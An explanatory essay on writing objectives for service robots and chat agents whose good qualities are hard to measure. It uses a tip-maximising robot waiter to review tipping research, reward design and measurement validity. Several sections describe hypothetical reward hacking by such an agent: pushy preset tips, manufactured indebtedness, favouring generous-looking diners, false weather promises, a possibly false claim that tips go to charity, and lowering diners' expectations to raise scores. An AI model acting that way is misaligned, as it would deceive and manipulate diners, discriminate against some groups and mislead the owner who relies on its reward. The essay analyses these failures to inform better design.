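# Writing objectives for agents that serve people when the qualities that matter are hard to measure

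## The tipped robot waiter and the problem it poses

Artificial agents that serve people, such as delivery robots, chat assistants and automated sales callers, pursue an objective set by their designer. An objective has to refer to something a machine can register, but sensors mostly can't detect the qualities that make service good, such as comfort, courtesy and trust. Suppose a restaurant owner has bought a robot waiter and asks a designer for only one thing, that it earn better tips. Tips are easy to measure, since the payment terminal records each one to the cent, but the request still involves most of the difficulties of the subject.

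### What the designer has to write down

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, starts with an agent that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions, to which the environment responds. Here the agent is the robot's software and the environment is the dining room, including the diners. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Part of the waiter's policy might be "If the plates are empty and the conversation has stopped, offer dessert." At each step the agent also receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. In the simplest design for the waiter, the reward is zero until the diners pay, when it equals the tip in dollars.

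The adding up has a wrinkle. Designers usually shrink a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. The agent then maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's worked example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. So a $10 tip counts as $8.60 if the diners pay after fifteen steps and as $8.40 if they linger for two more. The robot now has a slight incentive to hurry the table along. The owner may not want that at all, and it came in through a parameter whose other job is to keep the sum finite.

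The target is what the designer wants, such as well-served diners. When no sensor can measure the target, the designer substitutes a proxy, which is a quantity the machine can measure. The tip is the obvious candidate. The diner's satisfaction is a hidden variable because the robot cannot observe it, though it affects the tip and probably whether the diner returns. Engineers can plan around such variables. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), for example, treats a user's preferences as hidden states in the robot's planning problem.

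All this assumes that a goal can be expressed as a single number to accumulate, an assumption researchers call the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold, rather than confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a single number can't represent goals whose parts are incomparable (neither outcome is better, and they aren't equally good either) or incommensurable (no common scale measures both). An owner who holds that no amount of tip money makes up for humiliating a guest seems to have such a goal. A designer who writes "the tip, minus 50 for every humiliated guest" has decided that 50 in tips makes up for one humiliation, which the owner never agreed to.

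The waiter is an embodied agent, a robot that moves among people. *Robot waitresses bring sci-fi to Karachi* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that such robots are increasingly common in chain restaurants in China and elsewhere in East Asia. They are no longer unusual in Austria, according to *Humanoide Roboter* (Prazak, 2026), and at least one restaurant in Florida, where tipping is customary, is trying them out, according to *New BellaBot delivering food at Hollerbach’s German Restaurant in Sanford* (McKenzie, 2026). Designers of agents that deal with people through text or speech face the same problem. Instead of a tip, a support chatbot gets a star rating and a sales agent gets a purchase. In each case the result depends on how a person reacts, the agent sees only the outward part of that reaction, and the agent's actions can change the person as well as the outcome.

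### Three readings of "better tips"

The owner's request could mean any of these:

- The money is the end. The owner wants more tip income, and the diners' state of mind matters only so far as it brings money in.
- The tip stands for the diner's satisfaction. The owner wants people to leave happy and takes the tip as a sign that they did.
- The tip stands for service that is good for diner and owner over time. The owner wants people to eat well, come back and recommend the place, at a cost the business can bear.

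If the goal is the money itself, the tip is the target and not a proxy. If the tip stands for satisfaction, the terminal wrongly records a failure when a delighted diner leaves nothing. If the owner cares about the long run, even a perfect measure of tonight's satisfaction would be only a proxy, since a robot could raise it by giving away desserts until the restaurant went out of business.

On an ordinary evening nobody needs to choose between the readings, because good service plausibly moves all three quantities in the same direction. Its effect on the tip may be small, since service explains only about 5% of the differences in tips between parties in the same restaurant, according to Modern Restaurant Management's *The Science Behind Gratuities*. The choice matters when the agent finds a way to raise the tip without improving the service.

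### A preset tip of 30%

Suppose the robot also controls the payment screen and learns to show a 30% tip already filled in, with a smaller button for other amounts. The food and service stay the same.

This probably works as a way of making money. Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, studied New York taxis, where different vendors supplied the payment screens and changed them at different times, and found that raising the suggested percentages by five points raised tips. An experiment by Warren, Hanson and Yuan (2021), in *Who's in Control?*, is consistent with this. They asked 139 people to imagine buying food or drink in a familiar setting, then showed each person one of four tip menus, ranging from 5/10/15% to 20/25/30%, with the option of entering another amount. The menu accounted for 41% of the variation in tips.

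But income also depends on how many people tip at all, and the evidence on that is mixed. Warren and colleagues describe two conflicting analyses of New York taxi records. The earlier one found that higher suggestions pushed more passengers to leave nothing, while Hoover, after allowing for time trends and differences between vendors, found no support for this. Even if some diners stop tipping, the robot can still earn more. If diners now leave 18% on average, and under the new screen each of them either accepts 30% or leaves nothing, the robot earns more as long as more than three in five accept. However, *Pro tip* (Goh, Jungck and Stevens, 2022) found that paying by screen increased customers' negative feelings without increasing their tips. It compared ways of paying, not high and low presets, so it doesn't contradict the taxi results, but it does mean that a tip screen won't necessarily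 bring in more money.

It is harder to tell whether the preset also damages satisfaction, because two analyses of data from Washio, a laundry and dry-cleaning app, reached conflicting conclusions. Washio had randomly assigned its customers to one of eleven tip menus. Alexander, Boone and Lynn (2021), in *The Effects of Tip Recommendations on Customer Tipping, Satisfaction, Repatronage, and Spending*, examined 94,571 orders and found that the menus changed the size of tips but had no effect on satisfaction ratings, how often customers came back or how much they spent. They concluded that recommending larger tips looks safe, at least between 5% and 25%. Warren and colleagues used only the three menus that differed purely in level (5/10/15, 10/15/20 and 15/20/25%), which left 20,537 ratings from 6,714 customers. They found that ratings fell as the suggested tips rose, by about 0.03 points per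 step, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.060. The effect is very small and only just distinguishable from none, so it's not surprising that the other analysis missed it.

Warren and colleagues compared these ratings with those from before the app asked for tips. They found, without having predicted it, that asking with the lowest menu slightly raised ratings and asking with the highest slightly lowered them. So the request itself doesn't seem to be what annoys people.

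Neither analysis of the laundry data includes suggested tips as high as 30%, but the imagined purchases do, and there the damage is larger. Warren and colleagues combined a star rating, willingness to recommend the business and willingness to return into one score. People who saw the 20/25/30% menu scored about 0.8 standard deviations below those who saw 5/10/15%. The higher menu lowered this score while raising tips, though its effect on the score was much smaller (it explained 8.5% of the variation, against 41% for tips). A single prefilled 30% is arguably pushier than a menu of three, so if anything the robot's screen should do worse. On the other hand, these people were only imagining a purchase and could report irritation in a questionnaire without consequence.

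The same weakness matters even more for the long-run reading, because participants reported only whether they intended to return. The laundry customers had actual chances to return, and Alexander and colleagues saw no change in how often they did. But Warren and colleagues point out that those customers, whose average bill was over $70, were probably not very sensitive to price. *Tip Pressure Might Work in the Moment*, an article by tipping researchers in The Ann Arbor Independent, argues that customers who feel pressured are less likely to come back. The 30% preset will likely bring in more money and may well leave diners less satisfied, but nobody has shown how it affects a restaurant's regulars. The robot's reward reflects only the money. If the owner meant either of the other readings, the reward would keep rising whether or not the robot was doing harm, and the designer would see nothing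 wrong in the tip records.

### Why social factors resist measurement

The designer might respond by measuring satisfaction directly and rewarding that. Five features of social qualities stand in the way.

The qualities that matter in a robot waiter's service are hard to measure because they are impressions in the diner's mind. *One Soy Latte for Daniel* (2024), a study of how a robot waiter can signal whom it is serving, cites earlier work in which diners who saw a restaurant robot as warm and competent were also more satisfied with the service. A camera can at best pick up traces of these impressions. Murphy illustrates the general problem, called perceptual aliasing, with a robot that sees a door. The same image fits many places in a building, and each may call for a different action. A robot waiter faces this problem when a table goes quiet. The couple may be content or quarrelling, and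 the right moment to offer dessert depends on which.

Tips also depend on norms. Warren and colleagues argue that people tend to read the middle option on a menu as the normal one, so 15% is generous on a screen that offers 5/10/15% and the least one can decently leave on a screen that offers 15/20/25%. One of their respondents said that leaving 15% when the alternatives were 18% and 20% made her feel "a bit stingy". A designer who learns what a 15% tip indicates in one restaurant therefore can't assume that it indicates the same in the next, let alone in a country where people rarely tip.

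People differ even under one set of norms. Warren and colleagues asked 219 people what they normally tip, then showed each person a menu with that amount as either the highest or the lowest option. People whose usual tip was the lowest option responded worse than those whose usual tip was the highest, by 0.4 standard deviations. A 20% button can therefore be high for one diner and low for another at the same table. Diners also differ in the manner they prefer. One customer of the robot waitresses in Karachi told reporters that she preferred them to human staff because a machine is "without any emotions", so designers can't assume that every diner wants warmth.

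Many of the effects that matter arrive late. Murphy's rule of thumb is that an agent with discount factor γ = 1 − 1/T looks ahead on the order of T steps. At 0.99 that is about a hundred steps, so a waiter that takes one step a minute has a horizon roughly as long as a long dinner, and a diner's return next month lies far outside it. Designers also commonly divide an agent's experience into episodes, such as one conversation with a chatbot or one meal, and rewards that come after an episode ends aren't counted, whatever the discount factor. To count return visits, a designer would have to link them to the earlier meal. The engineer behind the Karachi robots hopes to add cameras so that they recognise guests and remember their orders; without something like this, a robot can't tell a regular from a stranger. Early results can also mislead. Staff in Karachi say that the robots' novelty has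 brought a surge of customers. That effect will probably fade, and a designer could wrongly credit it to the robots' manners.

The last difficulty is that the agent can change what the designer is trying to measure. In the standard model of online advertising, as Murphy describes it, the choice of advertisement affects whether the visitor clicks but not which page or visitor comes next. A waiter, however, deals with the same people repeatedly, if only over one evening, so its actions can affect how they tip later. The University of Michigan School of Information, describing Hoover's taxi study, notes that tourists may take their idea of a normal tip from the payment screen itself. When the suggested tips went up, passengers travelling to or from tourist destinations became 35% more likely to tip above the average of the tips that people typed in by hand, while New York residents raised their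 tips by less. If a customer who learned what to tip from the robot's screen later leaves 30% without prompting, part of that tip is due to the robot's own suggestion. A designer who treats the whole tip as a measure of the service will be wrong by an amount that the tip records can't reveal.

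## What tips actually measure

The size of that error depends on how closely tips follow service. Researchers have studied this for decades, usually by asking diners to rate the service and comparing the ratings with the tips they left. They keep finding a real but weak relationship.

### How closely tips follow service

The usual measure of such a relationship is the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when their plotted values all lie on a rising straight line. In *Tip Levels and Service*, Lynn (2003) reports an average r of .11 between service ratings and tips as a percentage of the bill, across 14 studies of 2,645 dining parties at 21 American restaurants. In *A meta-analytic review of tipping compensation practices*, Banks, Woznyj and colleagues (2018) pooled 74 samples with 12,271 people and found an r of about .15.

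Squaring r gives the share of the variance in tips that service ratings account for. Suppose someone has to guess the tip at each table. With no information about the table, the best guess is the average tip, and the average squared error equals the variance of tips. If the guesser knows the service rating and uses the best-fitting straight line, that error shrinks by the fraction r². With r = .15 it shrinks by .15² = .0225, or about 2%, and with r = .11 by about 1%. The more recent 5% figure from Lynn's interview with Modern Restaurant Management corresponds to an r of about .22. The figures may differ partly because analysts treat unreliable ratings differently, and such ratings pull a correlation towards zero. On any of these figures, nearly all the variation in tips is unrelated to rated service.

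If a restaurant owner compares two tables and assumes that the one with the larger tip got the better service, the owner will be right only slightly more often than a coin toss. If ratings and tips followed a joint normal distribution, which they do only roughly, the probability of being right would be ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between them. That is 55% at r = .15 and 57% at r = .22, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

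The weak correlation between tips and ratings doesn't seem to be caused by diners' tendency to give ratings near the top of the scale, although this bunching could hide a stronger relationship. Lynn describes a test with 396 parties at four restaurants in Ithaca, New York, in which some diners used an ordinary scale and others used a new one that spreads ratings out more evenly. The correlation was .19 on the ordinary scale and .16 on the new one. The weak correlation also doesn't seem to be limited to Americans, who may tip whatever happens because they know that servers' wages are low. A survey of 342 parties in Hong Kong found a correlation of only .06, too small to distinguish from zero.

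An owner could average a robot's tips over thousands of meals, which should cancel out much of the difference between generous and stingy diners, but Lynn found no evidence in data from restaurant chains that this makes tips a better measure. Across 96 restaurants in one chain, average tips correlated at .14 with average customer satisfaction. Across 59 restaurants in another, they correlated at −.05 with the ratings of mystery shoppers, people whom a company pays to pose as customers. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. These results don't prove that averages are useless, because restaurants in the same chain probably give similar service, which leaves little variation for tips to track. Lynn still concluded that managers shouldn't use tips to measure customer satisfaction or the performance of a server or restaurant.

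Service was still the strongest of the predictors that Banks and colleagues compared. They also found gaps in tips by race and gender. So the designer can't make tips an accurate measure of service by subtracting one dominant nuisance factor.

### The person who tips matters more

Most of the remaining variation seems to lie in the customers. The best evidence comes from Uber, which added tipping to its app in 2017. *The Drivers of Social Preferences* (Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 40 million trips over four weeks. Riders tipped on about 16% of trips. About 60% of riders never tipped during those weeks, and only 1% tipped on every trip. The average tip was $3.11 on tipped trips and about 50 cents across all trips. These amounts don't carry over to the robot waiter, because tipping is a much stronger custom in restaurants. Lynn cites an estimate that 98% of diners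 at full-service restaurants leave something.

The method does carry over, because the same rider meets many drivers and the same driver meets many riders. Chandar and colleagues estimated a separate effect on the tip for each rider, each driver and each combination of place and hour, then compared the spread of these effects. In six cities, the standard deviation of the rider effects was about three times that of the driver effects. The restaurant figures use variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so on that scale riders account for roughly nine times as much as drivers. When the comparison covered only riders and drivers with similar numbers of trips, the ratio of standard deviations stayed at about three in cities where people tip a lot and fell to about two where they tip less.

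Riders responded to the quality of the driving, which Uber could estimate from sensors in drivers' phones. Tips averaged 1.3 cents less on trips with hard braking and 2.9 cents less on trips with speeding. Late pick-ups also lowered tips, by less than a cent for a typical delay. But rides that took longer than expected earned larger tips, by 3.6 cents for each standard deviation of delay. Chandar and colleagues suggest that some of these riders had asked the driver to stop or wait, and tipped for the trouble. An agent that learned only from tips might conclude that driving slowly increases them.

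Other differences had little to do with the ride. Women drivers received 10–12% more in tips than men, but the gap disappeared by age 65, mainly because male riders tipped older women less. Drivers who had switched the app to a language other than English received nearly 30% less. If diners treat robots similarly (an open question), a designer who chooses a robot's voice and name to increase tips would be catering to diners' prejudices.

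Familiarity also raised tips. Among riders and drivers who met exactly twice, riders tipped 27% more the second time. They didn't start tipping other drivers more, as they should have if they were hoping for better service when they met a driver again. The increase was also about as large when the rider and driver used the app in different languages and so presumably talked less. Chandar and colleagues conclude that exposure alone seems to be enough to raise tips. A restaurant robot's tips might therefore rise as it keeps meeting the same regulars, even if its service stays the same.

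The Uber study also included an experiment on suggested amounts, with more than 10 million observations. Each rider saw one of eight sets of three buttons, from $1, $3 and $5 up to $2, $4 and $6. With the highest set, the share of trips that were tipped fell from 16.2% to 14.9%, but the average tip when riders did tip rose from $2.89 to $3.23. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the average tip over all trips rose only from 46.7 to 47.9 cents, about 2.5%.

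Studies of New York taxis had found larger effects. Chandar and colleagues think privacy explains the difference, since a taxi passenger tips in front of the driver and an Uber rider tips on a phone after the trip. A diner alone with a robot's payment screen may be more like the Uber rider, and if so, the 30% preset would bring in less than the taxi results suggest. This may not apply to a diner on a first date, who tips in front of someone else.

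### What servers can do to raise a tip

Researchers have also run experiments in which a server does something at some tables but not others. The table below combines Lynn's summary of the results with details of the settings from SciTechDaily's *12 Scientifically Tested Ways to Earn More Tips* (2022).

| Tactic | Setting | Tip without it | Tip with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introducing oneself by name | Sunday brunch, Huntington Beach, California | 15% | 23% |
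| A large smile | Cocktail lounge, Seattle | 20 cents | 48 cents |
| Touching the diner's palm twice, for half a second each time | Two restaurants, Oxford, Mississippi | 12% | 17% |
| Crouching beside the table | Two restaurants, Houston | 15% (waiter), 12% (waitress) | 18% (waiter), 15% (waitress) |
| Writing "Thank you" on the bill | Upscale restaurant, Philadelphia | 16% | 18% |
| Writing a forecast of good weather on the bill | Italian restaurant, New Jersey | 19% | 22% |
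| Giving sweets, then unexpectedly offering more | New Jersey | 19% | 23% |

Several of these effects depend on details. A single touch on the shoulder raised tips only to 14%. A smiling face on the bill raised a waitress's average tip from 28% to 33%, but not a waiter's, which fell from 21% to 18%. Writing a forecast of bad weather brought in smaller tips than writing nothing.

Lynn cites a survey of 1,393 parties in Houston in which tips were about 1.5 percentage points higher for each extra point the party gave the service on a five-point scale. The two touches on the palm added five percentage points. On these numbers, a second of contact adds more to the tip than the difference between mediocre and excellent service.

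The exact sizes of the effects are somewhat doubtful. The servers knew which tables were getting the treatment and may have been warmer there in other ways. Many of the experiments were run in only one or two restaurants, and Chandar and colleagues criticize tipping research for relying on small samples. But experiments have found effects for so many different tactics that it would be surprising if none of them worked.

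Lynn explains why servers' tactics can affect tips much more than the quality of service does. A server who crouches by the table or touches a diner seems friendlier, and people don't like to disappoint someone friendly. Smiles and good weather forecasts improve the diner's mood, and sweets make the diner feel obligated. These tactics can raise the tip even if the server does the job no better. Lynn recalls a practitioner who valued them mainly because he thought higher tips meant more satisfied customers, and says he was wrong.

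Touch is a harder case because it has also raised diners' ratings of the service. Perhaps the touch did improve the service, if good service is partly an impression in the diner's mind. But if good service means getting the right food at the right time, the touch distorted both the rating and the tip. A designer who replaces tips with ratings still has to decide which definition of good service to use.

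### What a tip-maximising agent would do with this

The share of variance in tips that a factor explains depends on how much that factor happened to vary in the records. An agent's gain from changing the factor depends on how far the agent can move it and how much the tip changes in response. So the finding that service explains 2% of the variance doesn't show that an agent would gain little by improving service, and a factor that explains more of the variance isn't necessarily a bigger danger.

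Suppose the tip at a table is

T = a + bS + cL + e

where S is the quality of service, L is 1 if the server uses some tactic and 0 otherwise, and e covers everything else, including the diner's generosity. If S, L and e are unrelated to each other, service accounts for a share b²Var(S)/Var(T) of the variance and the tactic for c²Var(L)/Var(T). But an agent gains b by improving service one unit, and c by adopting the tactic. Var(S) and Var(L), which reflect what human waiters happened to do in the past, have dropped out.

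Suppose tips have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and servers use a tactic that adds 5 points at one table in a hundred. The tactic accounts for 0.25% of the variance in tips, while service with a correlation of .15 accounts for nine times as much. Yet using the tactic at every table would raise the average tip by almost 5 points, while improving service by a full standard deviation at every table would raise it by 1.5 (assuming the correlation is causal). Even a tactic that no server has tried, and that therefore explains none of the variance, could raise tips more than any other change.

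By contrast, the diner's generosity, which is part of e, explains much of the tip. The robot can't easily change it, but may be able to choose whom it serves. If the 60% of Uber riders who never tipped took as many trips each as the others, a driver who could avoid them all would average about $1.25 a trip in tips, compared with 50 cents for other drivers, without driving any better. Avoiding hard braking adds only about a cent a trip.

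Norris, Taylor and Taylor (2024) interviewed restaurant servers for *Just the tip* and found that they, too, change their style of service for groups of eight or more and for regulars. A robot could do this more systematically, using data from its sensors and the booking system. In the Uber data, riders from areas with more Black and Hispanic residents tipped less on average. A robot that learned to predict tips from similar cues might keep some groups waiting longer, even if nobody had put race into its objective.

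Some of the ways a tip-maximising robot can earn more also improve the service. It can bring the right dishes sooner, notice an empty glass and avoid interrupting. Reading the order back probably improves the service too, since it should catch mistakes. In a Dutch restaurant that SciTechDaily describes, 78% of customers tipped a waitress who repeated their order and 52% tipped her when she only said something like "Coming up!", though the researchers' explanation was that people like those who imitate them. A friendly greeting or a joke may make the evening nicer, which some diners would count as service and others wouldn't.

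The remaining levers can raise tips with no improvement in service:

- Changing how the robot asks. It can preset a high amount, or ask while the diner's companions are watching. Even a credit-card logo on the tip tray raised tips from 16% to 20% in one restaurant, and the effect extended to people who paid in cash.
- Creating a sense of debt, for example with sweets just before the bill.
- Raising the bill. Tips in dollars follow the size of the bill more than anything else, and a waitress who kept suggesting cocktails, starters and desserts raised both the bill and the tip by 23%. On a busy night the better move is to hurry diners out, and Lynn advises servers to turn tables quickly when people are waiting.
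- Choosing the diners, by giving more attention to tables that look generous.
- Telling people what they want to hear. Lynn recommends the weather forecast only when it is true. A robot with the tip as its reward would promise everyone sunshine, unless rain the next day somehow reduced its tips.

An owner who cares only about money may be happy with several of these, particularly the larger bills.

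### Tips to a machine

All of this evidence concerns human servers, and people may not tip robots for the same reasons, or at all. Staunstrup (2026), in *Nu vill robotar ha dricks* ("Now robots want tips"), reports a survey in which about 11% of people said they would tip a robot bartender, though the share was much higher among those who had met one. Lynn told reporters that people tip to reward service, to help low-paid workers or because of social pressure, and that almost none of these reasons apply to robots.

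Customers' willingness to tip seems to depend a great deal on who gets the money. *Robo-tipping with a purpose* (Moriuchi and Murdy, 2025) reports a series of experiments on how customers see restaurants that use robots and ask for tips. According to *A novel restaurant tipping point*, a summary from Moriuchi's university, RIT, customers preferred voluntary tips to mandatory ones, and the robot's appearance had no effect on how they saw the restaurant. They were most willing to tip when the money went to a social cause, and less willing when it paid for bonuses or professional development.

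The Tipsy Robot, a bar in Las Vegas where robot arms mix the drinks, adds a 10% service charge to every bill. After a customer complained in a viral video, its general manager told Fox News that the bar shares the money among its eight hourly employees, and that customers who hear this often add a cash tip. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his account fits the experiments. The charge doesn't measure service, because every customer pays the same percentage. American employers may not keep tips meant for human staff, but Holona Ochs, a political scientist whom Staunstrup quotes, says there is no established legal standard for who owns a robot's tip.

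The timing of the request matters too. According to Temple University, Lu, Deng and Cai showed more than 730 people online scenarios set in coffee shops, varying whether an employee was present, whether the request came before or after the service, and whether customers could see the drink being made. Requests before service often caused discomfort and uncertainty, and customers who felt watched or unsure of the quality were less satisfied. Requests seemed fairer when people could see the work. A robot that carries plates from a closed kitchen shows the diner very little work. If it also asks for the tip along with the order, the amount can't depend on how well it serves the meal, so the robot couldn't learn anything about serving from the tip.

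*Tipping Dilemma in Restaurants' Age of Automation* describes two experiments with American consumers on automated services such as self-service kiosks. Explicit requests for a tip seemed more unfair to people who felt more obliged to give one. These people presumably leave most of the tips, so requests may also annoy the customers who tip most.

A robot's tips depend partly on where diners believe the money goes, and the robot may control what they believe through its payment screen. If it tries out different messages and keeps whichever earns most, it could settle on "All tips go to charity", which would earn just as much if the owner kept the money.

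## Turning a social quality into a measurement

A designer who gives up on tips could try to measure good service itself. Psychologists have long faced the same problem in measuring qualities like anxiety and intelligence, and their methods apply to the waiter's service with little change.

### Constructs and operationalisations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and a diner's satisfaction are both constructs. Researchers now use the word more broadly, to include service quality as well. An operationalisation is a procedure that turns a construct into numbers, such as "ask each diner to rate the service from 1 to 7".

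Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct (the quality of interest) and its operationalisation (how it is measured). One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and measured need by the cost of care. But costs also depend on access to care, so Black patients with the same needs as white patients had very different costs. Only 18% of the patients that one such system selected were Black, and predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have fixed this.

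The mismatch can also start earlier, with a vague construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework by Wallach and colleagues that separates the background concept (everything people might mean by "good service") from the systematised concept (the definition the designer chooses). The instrument and its measurements come only after that definition. A designer who skips it will be unable to resolve cases like the touch on the palm, because no number of ratings can show whether the owner counts it as good service.

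### Reliability and validity

Suppose the robot weighs the plates it clears, and the designer uses the weight of the leftovers to measure how much people disliked the meal. The scale is reliable, meaning that repeated measurements of an unchanged quantity agree. If the robot weighs the same plate twice, it gets the same answer to the gram. But leftovers also depend on portion size and on how hungry people were when they arrived. The weight has low validity as a measure of dislike because it mostly captures something else. Averaging over a thousand plates gives a very precise figure for leftovers but doesn't improve its validity.

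A measure can also be unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But two measurements can also differ because the quality itself changed, since a diner may really be happier at dessert than when the bill comes.

Validity is harder to check than reliability because nobody has a record of true satisfaction to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl propose collecting many pieces of indirect evidence instead. In their example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are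 and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety is then the better explanation, partly because of those weak correlations with class and career aims.

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence. Here is how a designer might apply them to a questionnaire for diners:

| Aspect of validity | What the designer would check |
| --- | --- |
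| Face | The scores look plausible, so a table whose food never came isn't near the top. |
| Content | The questions cover everything the designer means by good service, and nothing else. |
| Convergent | The scores agree with other sound measures of service. |
| Discriminant | The scores don't follow things that should be unrelated, such as the weather. |
| Predictive | The scores forecast something outside the questionnaire, such as return visits. |
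| Hypothesis | The scores bear out what people already believe about service, for example that long waits make it worse. |
| Consequences | Using the scores doesn't harm diners or staff. |

AI researchers have recently started to apply these checks to their own tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) for convergent and discriminant validity. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that evidence of validity is often missing, and cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in support. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which is about tests of AI agents, describes content validity as whether a test covers the whole construct or only a part that is easy to measure.

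This matters for the waiter because a designer might have a language model read a transcript of the dinner and grade the robot's courtesy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same concepts to such automated judges. The designer could test the judge's reliability by giving it the same transcript twice. Even if the grades match, they may reflect how often the robot said "please" rather than how courteous it was.

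### How much noise can hide

Random error in ratings makes correlations look weaker than they are. So perhaps tips follow service closely after all, and noisy ratings conceal it.

To see how far this could go, treat each observed score as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the true scores. Random errors add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between the two measures, which gives the attenuation formula:

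observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Lynn's average correlation between service ratings and tips was .11. Suppose half the variance in the ratings is noise, so that their reliability is .5, and the terminal records tips perfectly, so that theirs is 1. The true correlation is then .11/√.5, or about .16. For the true correlation to be .5, the ratings would need a reliability of (.11/.5)², or about .05, which means 95% of their variance would have to be noise. Tips may be noisy too, since the same diner might leave a different amount after an identical meal. If tips and ratings both have a reliability of .5, the true correlation is still only .22.

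The formula corrects only for random error. If diners' ratings of the service actually reflect the food, the correlation would be misleading even if the ratings were perfectly reliable.

### Service quality as a difference

The best-known way to measure service quality is SERVQUAL, a questionnaire that the marketing researchers Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry introduced in *SERVQUAL* (1988). It has 22 pairs of statements. For each pair, customers rate what an excellent company in the industry would offer (E) and what this company offered (P). The score for each pair is P − E, which runs from −6 to 6 on seven-point scales.

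The pairs cover five dimensions: reliability (keeping promises), assurance (inspiring confidence), tangibles (equipment and appearances), empathy (attention to customers' needs) and responsiveness (readiness to help). A designer can therefore see that the robot is punctual but doesn't inspire confidence, which a tip wouldn't show.

Critics doubt that the same five dimensions fit every industry. They also find the term "expectation" ambiguous, since it could mean what customers predict, what they think they deserve or what they would ideally like. Expectations also change over time.

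Subtracting the expected score (E) from the perceived score (P) hides how high or low both scores were. A restaurant that scores 2 where customers expected 2 gets the same zero as one that scores 7 where they expected 7. Subtraction can also make the scores noisier, because it removes the variation that P and E share but keeps the errors in both. If P and E each have a reliability of .8, have equal variance and correlate at .5, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of P − E is (.8 − .5)/(1 − .5), or .6.

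Cronin and Taylor proposed SERVPERF, a version that drops the expectations and uses P alone. Carrillat, Jaramillo and Mulki (2007), in *The validity of the SERVQUAL and SERVPERF scales*, pooled 42 effect sizes from 17 studies and found that the two versions predicted overall service quality equally well. So the expectation questions double the length of the questionnaire without improving its predictions, though they might still help a manager see what to fix. The predictions are also weaker evidence than they look if the same customers supplied both the scale scores and the overall judgement, because a cheerful or polite customer would tend to rate everything higher. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create "a false sense of security".

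A designer also needs to revalidate a questionnaire written for human staff before using it on a robot. For example, SERVQUAL includes the statement that employees are "never too busy to help you", and it isn't clear what a diner would be judging by applying it to a robot. In *MUFaSAA Dataset*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues divide people's expectations of social robots into functional ones, about how well the robot does its job, and social ones, about how natural it is to deal with. It would make sense to score these separately, and to check that neither score just reflects how much the diner likes gadgets.

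### Raising the score by lowering expectations

Suppose diners rate the robot's service at 5 and their expectations at 6, for a SERVQUAL score of −1. The robot then learns to greet every table with "I'm slow and I often mix up orders." If expectations drop to 4, the score rises to +1, though the service hasn't changed.

SERVQUAL's wording offers some protection, because customers rate what an excellent restaurant would offer, and the robot's confession doesn't obviously affect that. But diners who think the question is about what they expected that night will give a lower rating.

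Dropping E from the score may not solve the problem either. Paepcke and Takayama (2010) led 24 people to expect either a lot or a little from a robot, either Pleo (a toy dinosaur) or AIBO (a robot dog). People with low expectations were less disappointed, whereas high expectations would have helped the robot if people tended to see what they expected to see. The study is very small and didn't test robots that serve diners, but it suggests that diners may subtract E in their heads, so that those who expect less report a higher P.

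Forbidding the robot to discuss its limits would be a mistake, because honest warnings help people. According to UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette*, Laurel Riek, a computer scientist, had people hang a banner with a robot she had programmed to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. Those who had heard it might malfunction recovered from the errors more quickly. Warnings can also lower expectations too far. Dennler and colleagues note that people then expect the robot to be useless. A diner who expects that probably won't ask it for anything.

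The score goes up whether a warning corrects an inflated expectation or creates one that is too low. The designer needs information from outside the questionnaire to tell these apart. If the kitchen's records show that the robot mixes up one order in 200, a warning that it "often" does so is false.

### Reading satisfaction from faces

A camera could replace the diners' questionnaire, and it would work well if each emotion had its own facial expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested that idea against the published evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. In one analysis they discuss, which combined 47 studies of 3,599 people, the intensity of an expression correlated at .32 with measures of the emotion, and the predicted expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*,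 later put the correlation at .30. They found full expressions in about 13% of episodes, and full or partial expressions in 23%. They concluded that the six classic basic emotions don't reliably come with their predicted expressions.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology, and argues that some choices about which studies to include made it look smaller than it is.

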